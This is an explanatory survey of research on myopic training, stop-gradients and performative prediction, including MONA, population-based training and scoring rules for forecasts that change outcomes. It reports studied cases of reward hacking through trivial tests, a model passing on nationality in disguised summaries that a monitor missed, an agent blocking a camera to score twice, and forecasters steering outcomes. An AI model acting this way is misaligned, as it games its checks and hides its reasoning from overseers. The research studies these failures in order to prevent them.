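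Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, and failures became common when the population was large and the copying frequent. The training added an outer loop that selected among learners by their results, but it didn't change the reward.

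Each learner had its own copy of the environment, so a learner that cooperated kept the benefit for itself. Selection could therefore favour learners that had invested in their own future. Ofer's argument needed this condition, but the population he imagined shared one world.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping. They moved the learners to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that each one's cooperation benefited whichever learner came next, which in effect brought the parasites back. Cooperation fell to nearly the level of ordinary learners, although with 10 learners and copying at every step it still reached up to 20%. This supports Demski's account better than the failures alone do, because the experimenters changed who received the benefit and the behaviour changed too.

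Sharing doesn't explain everything. Population-based training sometimes produced cooperation even when it evaluated learners on a single step, too short a time for a sacrifice to bring a later reward. Krueger and colleagues suspect this happens because a learner that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so it tends to be receiving the reward for that. They illustrate how cooperation can last with five agents that all cooperate. One switches to defecting, earns half a point and gets copied over a neighbour. In the next round the neighbour earns half a point, while the first defector gets minus half a point because of its earlier defection. The two keep overwriting each other, and the other three go on cooperating.

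Correlation could also mislead a learner with no outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, even though Krueger and colleagues had set it to ignore future rewards. They had to arrange a special starting point, without which the learner always defected.

Their last experiment simulated a simple news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article made them more interested in that kind of article and could make them more or less likely to return. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate faster, but its readership and their interests also changed faster. Above 60% accuracy, it caused more change than an ordinary recommender with the same accuracy. Context swapping didn't help here. Krueger and colleagues think it was unsuited to the task because the separate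 readerships drifted apart, so a recommender that suited one no longer suited the next. They programmed the simulated readers to respond to what they were shown, so the experiment shows that the training method can increase these changes but doesn't measure how much change occurs on real news sites.

### Opening and closing channels on purpose

Ordinary training can teach a language model to compute something now only because it will help with a later token. A model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it can read the internal results it computed at earlier positions. The backward pass follows these connections, so earlier computations get credit for improving later predictions. Demski's argument doesn't rule this out, because the path runs inside the network and not through the world, and the model still can't change the text it has to predict.

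Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, put a literal stop-gradient on this channel. Their model could still read its earlier results, but training no longer adjusted how it computed them to reduce errors at later positions. With the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the loss rose only from 3.28 to 3.40. A model that couldn't read earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so most of what helps later tokens seems to be a by-product of predicting the current one. The stop-gradient did far more damage in an artificial task that rewarded early preparation. In one version, it raised the loss from 0.003 to 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. The damage also grew with model size in tests on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026)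 uses the same stop-gradient to remove features that a model learns only because they help predict later tokens.

Researchers have also made training include channels of influence that it normally leaves out. In *Partial Agency*'s account of games, a player takes the others' strategies as fixed even though they adapt to his. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes agents that learn to consider how other players learn. These agents exploited ordinary learners by pushing them to cooperate on unfavourable terms, but two agents that had learned to do this came to cooperate with each other. Cooperation emerged only when the training pool included ordinary learners as well as learning-aware agents. Training can therefore reward the use of at least one channel that Demski's players ignore, which limits where his conjecture could hold but does not refute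 it.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. The model earned one reward for valid, correct tests and another for code that passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for passing also reached the test-writing step, and the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The researchers prevented this by crediting each step only with its own reward, which lowered the measured reward but improved the code. The pattern held across ten runs of each method. However, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it would have something to learn.

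They also found that the channel could reopen. In another task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a decision was then made from the summary alone. They constructed the data so that nationality always indicated the right decision. They credited the summary only with its own reward, but based that reward on how well a separate, fixed model decided after reading it. The model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries.

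## How stop-gradients differ from myopia, and what later work made of them

Myopia resembles a stop-gradient in that a myopic forecaster has no reason to exaggerate on Saturday to make Sunday easier, because it doesn't care about Sunday. But about three weeks after *Partial Agency*, Demski (2019) tried to define myopia exactly in *Defining Myopia* and found that his definition left stop-gradients out.

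### What a perfectly myopic predictor can still do

Demski imagines an agent that makes a series of decisions and receives a series of rewards. Let w(n, i) be the weight that decision n gives to reward i. The agent makes decision n so as to maximise

Σ w(n, i) · rᵢ

where the sum runs over all the rewards. Demski calls a full set of such weights a generalised objective, since each decision can have its own. Under absolute myopia, w(n, i) is 1 when i = n and 0 otherwise, so each decision counts only its own reward. Under episodic myopia, the weight is 1 for every reward in the same episode and 0 for the rest.

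Demski counts an objective as myopic if different decisions give the same rewards different relative weights. Suppose an agent divides each reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives, a form of hyperbolic discounting. Offered £10 now or £16 tomorrow, it compares 10 with 8 and takes the £10. Asked five days earlier, it would have compared 1.7 with 2.3 and chosen the £16, so it would gladly have committed itself in advance to waiting. With exponential discounting, where each day of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor, the agent would make the same choice both times.

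Absolute myopia prevents the bakery program's trick but not self-fulfilling prophecies, which are forecasts that are accurate because making them brought about the event. Suppose a newspaper prints a program's forecast of whether a play will sell out on opening night. If it prints 95%, so many readers book that the chance becomes 95%, and if it prints 50%, the chance is 50%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected Brier loss is 0.0475 for the first and 0.25 for the second. A perfectly myopic program chooses 95%, because this lowers its loss on the question it is answering. With a stop-gradient on the readers' reaction, a program at 50% would have no incentive to move to 95%, because it would evaluate that forecast as if the chance were still 50%.

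Demski also tried defining myopia as failing to take some Pareto improvements, changes that would raise some rewards and lower none. This covers a predictor that passes up the easier prophecy, but it describes only what the agent fails to do. When a reader complained that they had no idea what he meant by myopia, Demski replied that he was using the word for a cluster of ideas, and that any definition, including his own, was probably too hasty.

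In the comments, Hubinger proposed something stricter than absolute myopia, an objective that depends only on what the agent outputs and ignores the consequences. He thought objectives about the state of the world led too easily to full agency, and that an agent with an objective about its own experience might gather resources to run simulations of itself.

Demski worried that any goal about the world can be rewritten as a goal about outputs. If an agent wants a bank to survive, for example, we can score each sentence it might print by the chance that the bank survives after it is printed. That score is a function of the output, and an agent that maximises it behaves just as before. Hubinger agreed, and amended his proposal to "a function of the output that doesn't go through the consequences". But we can't tell from a list of outputs and their scores how the scores were calculated, so the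 amendment is a condition on the calculation. That condition is a stop-gradient, and it needs an exact statement of what the calculation may hold fixed.

### Forecasts that change the odds

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) supplied one for probability forecasts in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, citing Demski for the term. Let f(p) be the probability of an event once a forecaster has announced p, and let S(p, q) be the expected score for announcing p when the true probability is q. The scoring rule is strictly proper if, for every q, announcing p = q gives a higher expected score than any other announcement.

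A forecast is performatively optimal if it maximises S(p, f(p)), which counts its own effect. A forecast p* is performatively stable if

p* = argmax over p of S(p, f(p*))

so that no other announcement would score better in the world p* has produced. This is Demski's equation for a Nash equilibrium, with the event's probability in place of the other players. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecast is stable exactly when it is a fixed point, meaning f(p*) = p*. The proof takes two steps:

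1. Suppose p* is a fixed point. The true probability is then p*, and a proper rule gives no announcement a higher score than the true probability. So p* is stable.
2. Suppose p* is stable. It then scores best against the true probability f(p*). Under a strictly proper rule only one announcement does that, namely f(p*) itself. So p* = f(p*).

Suppose an oracle forecasts whether a town's petrol stations will run dry this week, and worried drivers fill their tanks when the forecast is high. The true probability is q = 0.225 + 0.25p, and the expected score is the Brier loss with its sign reversed:

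S = −q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p²

An oracle that optimises through q substitutes the formula for q and gets S = −0.225 + 0.2p − 0.5p². The slope is 0.2 − p, so the oracle announces 0.20. The true probability is then 0.275 and the score is −0.205. With a stop-gradient on q, the slope is 2(q − p), which is zero only when the forecast equals the true probability. This happens at 0.30, where the score is −0.21.

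The first oracle understates the risk because doing so makes a shortage rarer, and the expected Brier penalty is lower for rare events than for events near even odds. Drivers may be slightly better off, but anyone deciding how many spare tankers to order gets the wrong number. If the honest forecast had been above one half, the same oracle would have exaggerated the risk and caused more shortages.

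Optimising through q normally produces this kind of dishonesty. At an honest forecast the direct slope, 2(q − p), is zero, so only the indirect slope remains, which is (2p − 1) times the rate at which q responds to p. The indirect slope is zero only at even odds or where a small change in the forecast doesn't change q. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that when f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the optimal forecast is almost never honest, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of 0.

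To see how large the errors get, they simulated predictors without a stop-gradient. They generated 1,000 random worlds, each with five possible outcomes whose true probabilities depended linearly on the announced ones, and calculated the forecast with the best expected Brier score in each world. They abandoned 52 runs that took longer than two minutes, which left 948. The mean straight-line distance between the announced and true probabilities was 0.100, about the same as overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. In a quarter of the runs, the distance was above 0.138. The worlds were artificial, so these numbers don't show how large a real forecaster's errors would be.

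Choosing a better scoring rule only partly solves the problem. With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, some rule will make the optimal forecast as close to honest as desired. But the rewards for accuracy then vary greatly with the probability being forecast. An expert might stand to win millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds, but only a few cents when it is near one half. With three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

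### An honest forecast of a bank run

A forecast can be honest and still do harm. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points. Suppose the newspaper keeps replacing its forecast with the probability that the forecast produced. Starting from 0.5, it goes to 0.476, then 0.446, and on down to 0.1. Starting from 0.7, it goes to 0.718, then 0.738, and on up to 0.9. (A forecast of exactly 0.6 would stay put, but any small error carries it away.)

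Both end points are honest predictions, and neither came from an attempt to steer the bank's customers. Hubinger had said he wasn't very concerned about self-fulfilling prophecies as long as nothing adversarial was choosing among them. Here the starting point alone determines which one results, and starting above 0.6 still leads to a bank that will probably fail.

Removing the stop-gradient makes this case worse. With the Brier score, S(p, f(p)) is highest at p = 1. Wherever it started, the newspaper would end up announcing that a run is certain. A run would then follow with probability 0.946, and the expected loss would be 0.054, compared with 0.09 at p = 0.1 or p = 0.9. So the stop-gradient removes a constant push towards a run but doesn't make a run unlikely. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using honest predictors only where there is a single fixed point and it is desirable.

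### Training that keeps the stop-gradient, and training that removes it

In the petrol example, how training uses the score determines whether the forecaster learns to announce 0.20 or 0.30. Suppose training records y as 1 if the stations run dry and 0 if they don't, then differentiates −(y − p)² with respect to p. The slope is 2(y − p), which averages 2(q − p), the same as the slope with the stop-gradient. At a forecast of 0.20 the average slope is 0.15, so training raises the forecast, which eventually settles at 0.30.

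With policy gradients, by contrast, the forecaster tries various announcements, and training makes the ones that scored well more likely. An announcement of 0.20 averages a score of −0.205 and one of 0.30 averages −0.21, so the forecaster learns to announce 0.20. Training doesn't need a model of the drivers, because the scores already reflect their reaction. Q-learning over the possible announcements has the same effect. So does a search over training settings that keeps whichever gives the best total score, even if each training run inside the search has a stop-gradient. Krueger and colleagues tested this kind of outer loop.

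Repeatedly retraining on data gathered under the previous forecast keeps the stop-gradient, because the data is fixed during each round of training. A prediction market nearly keeps it if every trader has only a small share of the money. In a model by Treutlein and Hudson, the published forecast is an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their money, so a small trader can barely move it and does best by being accurate. If a few traders are large, the market's forecast can be wrong even when the small traders' forecasts are right.

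Keeping the stop-gradient doesn't guarantee that training settles. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No forecast matches the risk that results from it, so there is no fixed point, and a predictor trained by gradient descent with the stop-gradient would keep crossing the threshold. A predictor that optimised through its influence would settle on exactly 70%, the highest forecast at which the unit withholds the extra care, and 90% of these patients would die.

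*Transforming myopic optimization to ordinary optimization*, a 2021 LessWrong post by tailcalled, compares such cycles to rock-paper-scissors, where the best reply always changes once someone plays it. The post suggests minimising the gap between a model's loss and the lowest loss any model could get in the world the first model produced. This gap is zero exactly at a fixed point. For a Brier forecast, it is (p − f(p))². But minimising it means optimising through f again, and tailcalled warns that this may give a quite different result when ordinary retraining wouldn't converge.

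### Forecasters in competition

In his paper, Hudson tries to make honest forecasting the best strategy even for a predictor that takes its influence into account. He lists ways a predictor might come to do this even if nobody ran a gradient through its effect on the world. It might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or a selection process other than gradient descent might favour predictors that do this. It might also have learned from historical data and then generalise badly once its forecasts have effects.

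One remedy is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as how likely a patient is to recover under each of two treatments. The forecast would affect the outcome through the choice of treatment, so fixing the treatment removes that influence. But the forecaster can still influence which treatment the doctor picks. Suppose the true chances of recovery are 50% and 25%, and the forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it is honest, the doctor picks the first treatment, and its expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the first treatment works only 20% of the time, the doctor picks the second, so the false claim is never tested and its expected score rises to −0.56.

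Hudson solves this by using two forecasters and giving each its own score minus the other's. A forecaster now gains nothing by steering the doctor towards an easy case, because its rival finds the case equally easy. Lying is also risky. If the rival gives the honest 50% and the doctor goes by the more favourable forecast for each treatment, the doctor picks the first treatment and the liar scores −0.22. Hudson proves that it is an equilibrium for all the forecasters to be honest, and that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities. He also proves that, among scoring rules that don't favour particular actions, outcomes or forecasters, only zero-sum ones can do this. The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities.

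This builds Demski's parasite into the scoring, since a rival always shares the benefit of an easier question. Hudson tested it in a small simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. He deliberately ran the gradient through the forecasts' effect on the decision. Without competition, the models became more accurate about the actions they steered the decision maker towards but less accurate about the actions overall. With competition, accuracy improved on both measures and the decision maker got better results.

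In a second experiment, he started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Removing the gradient through the decision, in effect a stop-gradient, reduced the manipulation. Competition against an identical copy had about the same effect, as expected, since the two methods produce nearly identical gradients. Competition between two slightly different versions of the model reduced it faster and further. Hudson doesn't cite Demski here or call any of this a stop-gradient, although he co-wrote the 2023 post and paper that did.

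### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

MONA, from Google DeepMind, comes closer to absolute myopia. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In the method of Farquhar and colleagues, the agent in state s ignores later rewards and chooses the action a that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns only the steps whose value the overseer can see in advance.

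The researchers also tested MONA on the loan task, with the model itself making the decision from its own summary. Nationality again always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. In five runs with ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost none. When they changed only the nationality on the forms, the model's decisions became much worse, so it must have been passing on nationality in its summaries in a disguised form. In five runs with MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

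The third experiment was a small grid world in which an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the episode when it saw a block go in. With two blocks available, an agent could obstruct the camera's view with one and then score with both. Agents that planned far enough ahead did this. An agent that looked only one step ahead, guided by accurate approval, pushed in a single block as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task at all, but at least one planning horizon still gave good results without tampering.

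Here, as in Demski's theatre-like cases of prophecy, absolute myopia still lets the agent gain by influencing how the present step turns out. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence its current approval. This explains why the loan model went back to hinting at nationality when its approval came from another model's actual decisions, since the hint raised its approval within the step being scored. MONA's rule that approval must not depend on observed outcomes prevents this, and thereby does the job of a stop-gradient. The rule can't stop an agent from charming the overseer, or from cheating within one step, for example by writing code that recognises the expected tests and returns the right answers.

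A drawback of MONA is that an agent trained with it would have had trouble learning the move that the program AlphaGo played in a famous 2016 game of Go, which experts took for a blunder and later admired. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought people could still monitor them well enough.

MONA doesn't use Demski's term or cite him, but its senior author, Rohin Shah, had argued with Demski about partial agency in 2019. LessWrong's index of posts on myopia includes both Demski's posts and MONA.

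### Choosing among honest answers

Papers from 2026 take up the problem of the bank run, where several honest forecasts exist and something has to choose between them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes oracles that can answer with a set of probabilities. The paper accepts that answers change the world, since people consult an oracle to act on its answers, but it aims to remove the oracle's agency in how the world changes. When the set contains just one probability, the paper's condition is again that this probability be a fixed point.

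*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) puts the choice in a separate program. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset and must be able to estimate how likely an event would be if the system announced a given number. When training simulates the effects of an announcement, "no signal flows back" through it to the predictor. This is a stop-gradient on the announcement, though the paper describes it in terms of causal interventions. The paper also forbids choosing between versions of the predictor by how their forecasts turn out after release, because that would bring back the outer loop.

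The separate program then looks for announcements that would still be accurate once made, and chooses among them by explicit rules that people can inspect. For the bank, the predictor would supply the curve f, and the program could publish 10% because the alternative is a probable run. In Demski's FixDT, the agent also chooses among accurate beliefs by their consequences, but it judges those consequences by its own goals.

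If no announcement would be accurate, the program can publish one that comes close. In Hudson's intensive-care unit, the closest forecast is 70%, which misses the resulting death rate by 20 percentage points, while any higher forecast misses by at least 50. Publishing 70% would leave these patients without the care that could save most of them, unless the program's separate check for harm blocked the forecast.
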